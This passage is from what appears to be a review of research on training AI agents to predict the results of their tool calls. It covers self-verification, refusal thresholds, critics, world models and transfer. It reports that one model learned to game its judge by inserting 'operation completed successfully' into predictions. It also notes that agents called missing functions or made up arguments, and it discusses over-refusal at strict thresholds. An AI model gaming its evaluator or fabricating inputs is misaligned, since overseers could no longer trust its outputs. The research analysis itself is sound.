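The method improves consistency much more. When the model chose between two candidates on each attempt, pass^32 (the chance that all 32 attempts succeed) rose from 67.11% to 78.05%. The model wrote 64 candidates instead of 32, but the environment executed only 32 calls.

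Small improvements add up over many attempts. If each call is right 90% of the time, the chance of 32 correct calls in a row is only 3%. If the agent writes two candidates for each call and always recognises a correct one, it fails only when both are wrong, 1% of the time, and the chance of 32 successes rises to 72%. For a single attempt, the same experiment shows a gain of only 1.3 points, from 87.68% to 89.02%, even with 64 candidates. The paper does not explain why the 87.68% differs from the 84.26% in the table, although both appear to describe one random candidate.

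Because the same parameters write the call and predict its result, the same mistake can affect both. A model that misreads which month's rent is due will probably also expect the wrong payment to go through. Each forecast also covers only one call. If a forecaster were right 93.6% of the time and its errors were independent, it would predict ten consecutive results correctly only 52% of the time. The form of the prediction also matters more when looking further ahead. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, short descriptions of what changed on a web page work about as well as full pages for comparing the next few actions, but they degrade fastest over longer plans.

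### Refusing to make a call

Self-verification sampling always executes a tool call, even if the model predicts that every candidate will fail. Guo and colleagues therefore add a threshold. The agent makes the call only if the call's predicted chance of passing is above 0.92, and otherwise tells the user that it cannot complete the request reliably. They chose 0.92 after trying values from 0.5 to 0.99, and they don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing it.

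When the agent could refuse requests, about 94.5% of the calls it made were correct, however many candidates it considered. The share of requests it refused fell from 23.79% with one candidate to 13.33% with 64. These figures and the success rates without refusal are enough to estimate roughly what would happen to 1,000 requests.

| | Correct calls made | Wrong calls made | Correct calls refused | Wrong calls refused |
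|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate, no refusal | 843 | 157 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 candidate, with refusal | 720 | 42 | 122 | 116 |
| 64 candidates, no refusal | 884 | 116 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 candidates, with refusal | 819 | 48 | 65 | 68 |

About half of the refused calls would have been correct. With 64 candidates, the agent avoids 68 wrong calls but also gives up 65 correct ones. This is worthwhile for payments, where a needless refusal delays the user by a minute and a wrong payment may be hard to recover, but not for looking up the weather. More candidates make the agent more useful but not safer, since it makes slightly more wrong calls (48, up from 42).

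Many agents could be better at recognising when not to act. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examined conversations in which the benchmark temporarily withheld a function that the agent needed. The 70-billion-parameter version of xLAM-2, a model specialised in tool calling, passed 76.5% of these conversations but refused at some point in only 17% of them. Models often called the missing function anyway or made up an argument. They could still pass because the benchmark supplied what was missing on the next turn, which let them recover, and the checker evaluated only the final state.

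If a developer labels every call in a successful conversation as a success, a model trained on those labels will learn to predict that unjustified calls will succeed. Its predictions will then give it no reason to refuse them.

DyMo also depends on its labels. It predicts whether a call will pass a benchmark checker that has access to the right answer. A bank's logs record only whether a payment went through, so a model trained on them would confidently approve a valid payment to the wrong person.

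### How accurate are DyMo's forecasts?

After supervised training, DyMo's model predicted whether a call would pass with 93.62% accuracy. Because 71.04% of the calls in the same data failed, always predicting "fail" would have been about 71% accurate. The model made 78% fewer errors than that baseline, which is a strong result, though less strong than the 93.62% accuracy makes it look.

This high failure rate is odd, since the same model answers about 73% of the benchmark's prompts correctly. Either the calls came from another source, or the published table swaps passes and failures. The baseline would be 71% either way, because if the table is swapped, the trivial forecaster could always answer "pass" instead of "fail".

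Forecasts of failure also become harder to act on as an agent improves, because there are more correct calls to flag by mistake and fewer failing ones to catch. In the table as published, the model recognised 96% of failing calls and wrongly flagged 12% of correct ones. When 71% of calls fail, only 5% of the flagged calls are correct. If the agent improves until 87% of its calls succeed and those two rates stay the same, almost half of the flagged calls are correct.

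Guo and colleagues report a "true negative ratio" below 50% after reinforcement learning, and conclude that the model over-refuses, meaning that it rejects many correct calls. But a true negative rate is usually the share of failing calls that a forecaster recognises as failing. Under that definition, a rate below 50% means that the model expects most failing calls to pass, so the agent would make them.

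The rest of the paper fits this second reading better. It attributes the model's bias toward predicting success to the growing share of successful calls in training. It also reports strong recall, meaning that the model recognises most correct calls as correct. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, the main danger is therefore that the agent accepts failing calls.

At the stricter threshold of 0.92, the figures for one candidate imply that the agent refuses 73% of wrong calls and 15% of correct ones. Correct calls are much more common, so they make up about half of the refusals, and "over-refusal" is a fair description. Guo and colleagues may also have meant the share of refused calls that were wrong, which is 49%. A developer would need both error rates at the threshold the agent will use.

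### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A developer who sets a threshold also needs the predicted probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the calls given a 70% chance of success do succeed.

Models without special training are often far from this. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of early 2026 on 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that each finished patch was correct.

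| Model | Patches that were correct (%) | Average predicted chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 |

The estimates were also poor at separating correct patches from incorrect ones. The three models had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked correct patch has a higher estimate than a randomly picked incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates, but for GPT-5.2-Codex they fell about equally for correct and incorrect patches. A simple correction to the original estimates would have improved calibration more.

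Training can correct an agent's stated chances of success without making them much more useful. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter agent state, at every step in ALFWorld, its chance of finishing the task. The reward for the forecast is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated chance and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success.

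The average gap between stated chances of success and real success rates fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The average stated chance fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always answered "6%" would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would not help it choose between actions.

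Hathidara also separated two abilities that an overall score combines. The trained agent recognised earlier which tasks it was likely to fail, but it became no better at telling successful attempts at the same task from failed ones. In TextWorld, another text game, it did get better at telling these attempts apart during the first few steps.

Recognising hard tasks is enough for deciding when to refuse or ask for help. Choosing among candidate calls for the same request also requires predicting which calls are more likely to succeed, since the request's difficulty is the same for all of them. DyMo performs better with 64 candidates than with one, which shows that its predictions distinguish better calls from worse ones to some extent, at least for single function calls.

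### When accurate warnings do harm

Even a good forecast of failure can lower an agent's success rate, depending on how it is used. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate model, a critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether its attempt would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context.

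On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the critic reduced the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. Qwen3-8B lost at least 2 points under every version of the intervention, and GLM-4.7 gained nothing. In ALFWorld, the best version raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by 2.8 points from a baseline of only 5.8%.

An intervention can rescue a failing attempt, but it can also ruin one that was going well. If *f* is the share of attempts that fail without help, *r* is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of good attempts that it ruins, then

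Change in success rate = *f* × *r* − (1 − *f*) × *d*

Suppose that warnings rescue 15% of failing attempts and ruin 20% of good ones. The result depends on how good the agent already was.

| Success rate without warnings | Attempts rescued, per 100 | Attempts ruined, per 100 | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.5 | 14 | −9.5 points |
| 40% | 9 | 8 | +1 point |
| 10% | 13.5 | 2 | +11.5 points |

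Warnings help only if *f* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), which is 57% in this example. The formula cannot predict *r* or *d*, so Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring both on about 50 tasks before deployment. In their ALFWorld pilot, interventions rescued 12% of failing attempts and ruined 56% of attempts that would have succeeded. Because 89% of attempts failed without intervention, the net effect was still a gain of 4.7 points. The gain was smaller on the full set of tasks, which is unsurprising because the pilot had very few successful attempts from which to estimate the 56%.

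On HotPotQA, the agent would have answered correctly almost immediately in every ruined attempt. For example, when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man", the agent correctly answered "Gweilo". After three interventions, it answered in Chinese characters instead, and the benchmark marked it wrong. MiniMax-M2.1 often got stuck in such cycles of intervention, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

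The critic's AUROC of 0.94 is also less impressive than it looks. The test steps came from only 21 tasks, and the score compares steps from different tasks, so much of it may reflect which tasks were hard. On HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% when the critic decided when to intervene, and 49% when interventions came at random at the same rate, so the critic's timing was barely better than chance.

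Self-verification sampling avoids much of this danger. When DyMo's model wrongly rejects a candidate call, the agent makes another that it rates as more promising, and no warning enters its context to affect later decisions. A mistaken refusal still does some harm, but it cannot cause the agent to reconsider its calls over and over.

### Looking before acting

If an agent can check the facts behind its forecast, it doesn't have to rely on the forecast. For example, an agent that has never seen the balance of a checking account can't learn from a forecast that the account holds €640, but it can find out by requesting the balance, which moves no money.

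*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure called BlackSwan. Before any call that would change something, the agent states what the call should achieve and lists specific ways the call could be wrong. It then tests each suspicion using what it has already seen or new calls that only read data. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent withholds the call and writes another. In the rent example, it might suspect that the checking account is too low, request the balance, and switch to savings.

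BlackSwan uses prompts and requires no training. On the harder tasks of AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, it raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter model from 58.4% to 84.7%. The best alternative method reached 69.8%. With the model's extended reasoning turned off, the success rate was 81.6% when the agent fixed its list of suspicions before looking for evidence, and 72.7% when it formed them while checking.

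BlackSwan rejected 54% of the calls it reviewed, yet the agent improved. This suggests that something other than frequent interruption harmed the agents of Vasudev and colleagues. They warned the agent that it would probably fail, while BlackSwan gives it a new fact, such as the balance. Longer warnings without new facts did not reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation for each warning, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell further, from 37% to 25%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

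The checks take extra computation. On three of the four models Oh and colleagues tested, BlackSwan cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as an agent without checks. The agent also can't look up some facts in advance, such as whether the connection will drop during the payment. Training an agent to predict outcomes might help it form better suspicions, but Oh and colleagues did not test this.

### Forecasting experiments before running them

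Forecasts can also save time when a call is harmless but slow. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to agents that write machine learning programs, where each test may require training a model for hours. Unlike DyMo, MLE-World is a separate model. It has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 497,056 logged programs and their results, most of which were crashes or timeouts.

MLE-World takes as input a program, a description of the data, the installed software and the time limit. It first predicts the type of error, or no error, as a single token, and the probability of that token is used as a measure of confidence. It then writes the expected terminal output, the program's score and whether the program will produce a file to submit.

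MLE-World predicted the error type correctly for 86.4% of 1,700 new programs for tasks from its training. Always giving the most common answer for the task and stage of work scored 34.2%. Its predicted terminal output matched the real output for 77.9% of programs, compared with 41.1% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash without special training. The output matched for only 46% of programs that ran out of time, since the code does not directly show how long it will take to run.

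At each step, the agent writes four programs, uses MLE-World's predictions to select or combine them, and considers only the resulting program for execution. Ko and colleagues tried five ways of doing this on 17 tasks, with 12 hours for each attempt. The agent's average percentile on public competition leaderboards was 45.4 without MLE-World and between 47.1 and 52.1 for the five versions with it. Only the largest gain was more than twice its standard error. MLE-World had also learned from records of half a million programs for the same tasks, which no baseline agent could access.

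A more direct test compared the same search methods, starting from the same 150 situations, with and without the predicted output. The predictions raised the average percentile from 14.0 to 20.6 for the method that combines programs, and by 2.4 and 4.9 points for two other methods.

The agent can save more time by accepting confident predictions without running the program. It still runs any program that MLE-World predicts will set a new best score, so a wrong prediction can't become the final result. This reduced real running time by 30% to 40% without a clear loss of quality. In a separate test of one method, skipping runs based on confidence took 19% less running time than skipping them at random, with similar final results.

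DyMo's agent acts when it is confident and refuses when it is unsure. With MLE-World, the agent instead skips the run when the forecast is confident and executes the program when it is unsure, because even a failed experiment supplies the missing answer, though it wastes time. For a payment, the equivalent of running the experiment would be to request the balance.

MLE-World is much less accurate on tasks it wasn't trained on. Its predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of programs on tasks it was trained on, but for only 53.3% on three tasks left out of its training. DeepSeek's accuracy on those three tasks was 42.1%.

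## Transfer to other tools, tasks and larger models

Developers can't train an agent on every task or tool it will encounter, so prediction training is much more useful if its benefits extend beyond the training tasks. Some earlier results are encouraging. Early Experience improved success on unseen household tasks, and the 4-billion-parameter ActObs model got better at code editing after training only on terminal tasks. PaW agents trained on household tasks did better on shopping tasks than agents trained with GRPO alone. However, ECHO's reward-free training helped on some terminal tasks and hurt on others.

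### New problems with familiar tools

Lu and colleagues trained their search agents on questions from two datasets and tested them on those two and five others, always with the same search tool. They compared PaW with its baseline for each combination of two model sizes and two reinforcement learning methods. On average, PaW added 1.6 points on the training datasets and 1.5 points on the other five, where it helped in all 20 comparisons. The benefit was small, but it wasn't limited to the datasets used in training. It may still depend on documents the agents encountered in training, if the tool searches the same collection for every dataset.

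To test transfer to environments of varying similarity, Prime Intellect trained agents with ECHO in one environment at a time and tested them in four during training. One training environment was the Forth programming environment described earlier, where the agent never sees the test cases that decide its reward because the software uploads them only after the attempt ends. The other was web search, where the agent answers questions by searching the web and reading pages.

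The Forth agents based on the small model Qwen3-4B trained on difficulty levels 0 to 5 and were tested on level 6. Over 500 steps, training rewards were nearly the same with and without prediction, but the agents that learned to predict did consistently better on the harder test problems, whether the weight α was 0.05 or 1. They did about equally well whether they predicted only compiler and program output or documentation too.

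The advantage appeared again in 1,000-step runs with α at 0.5, provided the agent could take up to 200 turns. When Prime Intellect limited attempts to 10 turns, the agents earned higher training rewards but made no progress on the harder problems, with or without prediction. Training reward was therefore a poor indicator of generalisation.

The larger model was GLM-4.5-Air, which uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token. At α = 0.05, it collapsed early, but only on the Forth test. At α = 0.005, its training reward was similar to that of reinforcement learning alone, but it made fewer compilation errors, needed slightly fewer turns and did better on the Forth test for most of the first 500 steps. Then its test scores suddenly dropped. The comparison run without prediction completed fewer steps in the same time, so it is unclear whether its scores would have dropped too.

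Prime Intellect, which sells training infrastructure, published these single runs as curves with few numbers and no error bars, and its conclusions are stronger than the data justify. It marks as "True" the hypothesis that prediction makes learning faster and more efficient, although the small model earned indistinguishable rewards on Forth with and without prediction, and the search agent learned faster at first without it. There is better evidence that prediction helps agents with problems they had not trained on, as it did in three sets of Forth runs, at least until some of the runs broke down.

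### When an agent can memorise the output

At α = 0.05, the search agent trained with prediction did better on held-out questions than the one trained without it. Prime Intellect had expected prediction to suit search poorly, because an agent mostly has to memorise web pages to predict their wording.

One search run continued to almost 700 steps. Shortly before step 600, its training reward began to rise faster while its test scores on search and Wordle fell sharply. This is the usual sign of memorisation. At the stated 16 questions per step, the run would have made about four passes through the 2,230 training questions by step 560, although Prime Intellect writes that the change came after about one.

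The same calculation for the Forth runs, which used 419 problems, gives the following comparison.

| Run | Text the agent learned to predict | When performance fell | Passes through the data by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, search | Search results and web pages | Just before step 600 | About 4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Forth | Compiler and program output | Around step 500 | Almost 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, Forth, 200 turns | Compiler and program output, documentation | Around step 600 | About 23 |
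| Qwen3-4B, Forth, 200 turns | Compiler and program output | No fall in 1,000 steps | 38 |

In the last two rows, the run that included documentation broke down and the one without it did not, which supports the idea that text an agent can only memorise is riskier. But the training reward also collapsed in the run with documentation, so the agent had not simply memorised its training problems. The three declines also came after a similar number of steps despite very different numbers of passes over the data, so the total number of prediction updates may matter as much as repeated data. Prime Intellect describes no search run without prediction beyond 500 steps, and the reward in its shorter run without prediction was already falling after about 250 steps.

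In July 2026, Prime Intellect added ECHO to its open training software, with a separate setting for each environment. The company's *prime-rl gets an Algorithms layer* recommends ECHO for terminal tasks but "much less for search", arguing that predicting other people's documents leads to memorisation. That is too strong as a general rule, because the company's own search agent benefited for 500 steps, and Lu and colleagues' agents improved on unfamiliar questions with a loss designed to discount unpredictable text.

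A developer could train on prediction for only the first few hundred steps, as Prime Intellect suggests, or gradually lower its weight to zero, as Wang and colleagues do in *EnvRL*. Prime Intellect also proposes training only on tokens that the model still predicts poorly. This would avoid retraining on responses the model already knows, but in search it would also concentrate training on the least predictable text.

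### Unfamiliar tools

Prime Intellect's two other tests used tools the agents had not trained on. In Wordle, the agent finds a hidden word using feedback on its earlier guesses. The company's general-agent environment requires heavier tool use and both logic and retrieval. The table compares agents that learned to predict with agents trained on rewards alone.

| Training | Web search | Wordle | General-agent |
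|---|---|---|---|
| Forth, Qwen3-4B, 500 steps | Better | Better | Worse |
| Forth, Qwen3-4B, 1,000 steps, 200 turns | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Forth, Qwen3-4B, 1,000 steps, 10 turns | Worse, then level | Better | Better |
| Forth, GLM-4.5-Air, α = 0.005 | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Search, Qwen3-4B, α = 0.05, 500 steps | Better (held-out questions) | Better | Not clearly worse |

Only the Wordle benefit was consistent for the small model. Forth training helped web search in one set of runs and hurt it in another. The two sets used the same model and turn limit but differed in weight, batch size and the version of the Forth environment. With one run per setting, many of the differences in results could be due to chance.

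Prime Intellect plausibly attributes the reversal to a habit of looking things up, which the agents carried over from Forth to web search, where searching often is a good strategy. In the 500-step runs, agents that learned to predict consulted the Forth documentation more often and later did better at web search. In the 1,000-step runs with 200 turns, the agents without prediction looked things up more and did better at search. If this is right, prediction helped only when it strengthened the habit.

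It's less clear why learning to predict would make an agent consult documentation more, including when documentation is not a prediction target. The company hypothesizes that an agent with better expectations is better at noticing what it doesn't know, then stops looking things up once it has learned the language. The curves could also reflect a chance difference in exploration.

### From executing code to repairing it

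Researchers also tested whether prediction training transfers to different kinds of work by adding it earlier in training, with far more data. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming. The team first gave the model ordinary pretraining on 8 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 5 trillion, about 30% of which came from data chosen to teach it what code does.

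Part of this data consisted of execution traces from more than 120 million Python functions. A trace lists the lines a program executes and the values of its local variables before and after each line. For example, if `balance` is 2000 and the next line is `balance = balance - 900`, the model learns to predict that `balance` becomes 1100. The line serves as the action, but it comes from an existing program rather than from a tool call the model made.

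The team also used 3 million transcripts of agents repairing code, including failed attempts. The model learned to predict both the agents' actions and the responses to them, but the team masked half of the responses at random because they were repetitive.

The team trained 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of these datasets to separate their effects, then fine-tuned the models. It tested whether they could predict a function's output, find an input that produces a given output, and fix the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified.

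| Data added during training | Output prediction (%) | Input prediction (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the special datasets | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and execution traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and agent transcripts | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Execution traces raised output prediction by 29 points and input prediction by about 6, but did not help the models repair software. This is some of the clearest evidence that being able to predict the results of individual steps does not always improve performance on a longer task. The evidence is limited because these models had no reinforcement learning, the stage in which ActObs showed its benefits.

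Training on the agent transcripts added 3.7 points on SWE-benchVerified. If each task was attempted once, that would be about 1.5 standard errors. The model could also have learned by imitating the actions in the transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting responses. The finished 32-billion-parameter model solved 53.9% of the issues after reinforcement learning, but the team did not train a version of that size without the prediction data.

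The same project found that repeating data helped at first, then less, and eventually led to overfitting. The team settled on one to four passes per dataset. The Forth run used 38 passes, and may have avoided overfitting only because its agent kept generating new programs from the same problems.

### One model for seven domains

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a much broader project. Alibaba's Qwen team collected more than 10 million records of agents interacting with tool servers, search engines, terminals, code repositories, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. It trained models of 35 billion and 397 billion parameters to predict the responses in three stages:

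1. Continued pretraining teaches the model how environments respond, along with professional and factual knowledge.
2. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reason about a response before predicting it.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards predictions that resemble the real response.

In the pretraining stage, the team trains the model to predict only a small share of repetitive responses, such as those that mostly repeat the request. In the last stage, another language model judges each prediction. The model being trained learned to get higher scores from the judge by inserting claims such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions. The team therefore added a program that also checks the predictions for some of the data, and changed the judging so that such claims earned no credit where the response should match exactly.

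Training a model to predict terminal responses also improved its predictions in other domains. The team applied reinforcement learning to terminal data alone, starting from a 35-billion-parameter model with no earlier world-model training. After 100 steps, the model's score on a 100-point scale had risen from 32.8 to 47.0 for terminal responses, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for search and from 53.5 to 58.5 for tool servers.

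The team concludes that the model learned general knowledge of how environments respond. But the gains in the other domains appeared within 10 steps, which is a reason to doubt this. A model can't learn the contents of web pages from terminal output, so at least part of the search gain probably came from expressing existing knowledge in a form the judge preferred. The judging criteria were also nearly the same in training and testing.

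The more important experiment measured the model's actions. The team trained the same 35-billion-parameter model using only the reinforcement learning stage for prediction, in which it predicted one tool response at a time and made no tool calls. They then tested it as an agent without further training.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 64.5 | 67.9 |
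| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software issues) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts into tables) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday computer work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| Berkeley leaderboard v4 | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The gains are too consistent to be chance, and large for a model that practised no actions. The Qwen team counts the last three benchmarks as outside the training domains, but the Berkeley leaderboard does not fully fit that description because the prediction data included structured calls to tool servers and web searches. Web search, memory and multi-turn tool use together account for 8.3 of the 9.0 points gained on the leaderboard. The categories of mostly single calls improved by only about two points each, as expected if knowing consequences matters most when calls depend on one another.

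The experiment has no control trained with reinforcement learning for just as long on another task or with mismatched responses. Such a control matters because Che and colleagues found that coin-flip rewards produced most of the improvement in their household agents. Much of the gain here might also come from practice in careful reasoning over long transcripts.

The gains may also be less useful than they look, because the model was an internal checkpoint that had not completed Qwen's usual training. The released model of the same size, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench, about the same as the checkpoint after prediction training. The team calls prediction a warm-up for later agent training, but this experiment didn't include that later training, so it doesn't show whether prediction adds anything to a fully trained agent.

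Broad prediction training doesn't always help smaller agents. In a separate evaluation across four environments, Cai and colleagues compared prediction targets, including the next observation. They found that only their agent-authored targets improved on imitation alone in every setting.

### Predictions inside the agent's reasoning

The Qwen team argues that prediction training works because the agent learns to imagine how the environment will respond before it acts. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the address. Before prediction training, the model assumed that correct routing would be enough and kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After training, it predicted that the server would check the recipient before the route, added the address to the list of valid recipients, and completed the task.

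To measure prediction accuracy more widely, the team looked for steps on Terminal-Bench 2.0 where the model explicitly predicted the next response in its reasoning. They counted a prediction as correct if its meaning was consistent with the actual response. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, cutting the error rate by about 28%.

This result is a correlation, though the team calls it direct evidence for its explanation. The same training raised both prediction accuracy and task success, and either could have improved without the other. The measure also leaves out steps without an explicit prediction, so a model could raise its score by predicting only when it was confident. And if each model was scored on its own attempts, a better agent may have met easier situations. For example, an agent that avoids complicated mail settings never has to predict what they do.

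A stronger test would be to interrupt the agent after it writes a prediction, replace the prediction with a wrong one, and check whether the next call changes. If the agent still makes the same call, the prediction did not guide its decision.

### Larger models

Larger models have more capacity to learn both acting and predicting, but they have also already learned more about common tools before this training starts. The evidence is consistent with both effects. PaW's benefit on WebShop shrank as models grew. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, moving from a 1.5- to a 7-billion-parameter model reduced the benefit of predicting the next observation from 7.8 points to 2.6 on WebShop, and from 2.8 to 2.1 on ALFWorld.

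In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model gained more than the 8-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but less on tasks like those in training. Early Experience still improved models of about 70 billion parameters by a few points on website tasks.

Qwen's full training raised the average prediction score from 47.7 to 56.4 for the 35-billion-parameter model and from 54.7 to 58.7 for the 397-billion-parameter model. The larger model did not improve on tool-server responses. The team tested how prediction training affects actions only in the 35-billion-parameter model, so these results don't show whether the training would help a much larger agent act better.

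Prime Intellect considers ECHO promising for larger models because GLM-4.5-Air improved on Forth without getting worse elsewhere, while Qwen3-4B had mixed results. But GLM-4.5-Air was trained with a much smaller weight, which would reduce side effects in a model of any size.

The company trained GLM and Qwen with different optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates, so GLM's collapse at a weight that Qwen tolerated doesn't show that larger models are more fragile. GLM's optimiser, signSGD, uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so even a weak prediction gradient can set the direction of a full-sized update wherever the reward gradient is weaker.

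A model's familiarity with a tool may matter more than its size. A large model probably has little left to learn about listing files in a terminal, but a company's internal payment system could be as new to it as to a small model. GLM's early gains on Forth fit this view, but Prime Intellect calls the evidence "Unclear" because prediction also helped with familiar web searches.

### What carries over

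Prediction training could teach an agent facts about particular tools, teach it habits that work with many tools, or restore abilities that later training had weakened. Learning facts about Forth could plausibly explain the Forth gains, but those facts don't help an agent guess a hidden word in Wordle. A habit of checking feedback carefully might help with both Forth and Wordle.

Prime Intellect's evidence for restored abilities comes from measuring how well Qwen3-4B predicted 200 short Wikipedia excerpts before and after training. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed perplexity, but adding prediction lowered it in every training environment, most of all in web search.

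The company's explanation is that models learn to simulate the world during pretraining, by predicting enormous amounts of text, and that later training partly hides this ability. Two other results are consistent with this explanation. Ordinary SFT made the ActObs models worse at predicting terminal output, and GRPO made PaW's household model less accurate at picking the real response. If prediction training reverses such losses, practice in one environment could help in another without teaching the agent anything new about either.

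The large effect of search training on Wikipedia prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because web pages resemble Wikipedia. The smaller effects of Wordle and general-agent training are stronger evidence because their text is less similar. Better text prediction doesn't guarantee better actions. Training on prediction alone, without rewards, lowered perplexity the most but clearly made the agent worse at its tasks. Cai and colleagues also saw performance on ALFWorld drop sharply when they ran GRPO after next-observation training without an imitation stage in between.

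If the benefit comes from restoring general abilities, ordinary text should work nearly as well as tool responses. *CWM* does something similar in its final reinforcement learning, where a third of the training data repeats material from the earlier supervised stage, with a weight of 0.1, but it doesn't report results without this data. A direct test would train Forth agents with the same prediction loss on compiler output in one run and on Wikipedia in another. The ActObs study's control with unrelated logs is the closest to this test, but its published results only cover training before reinforcement learning.
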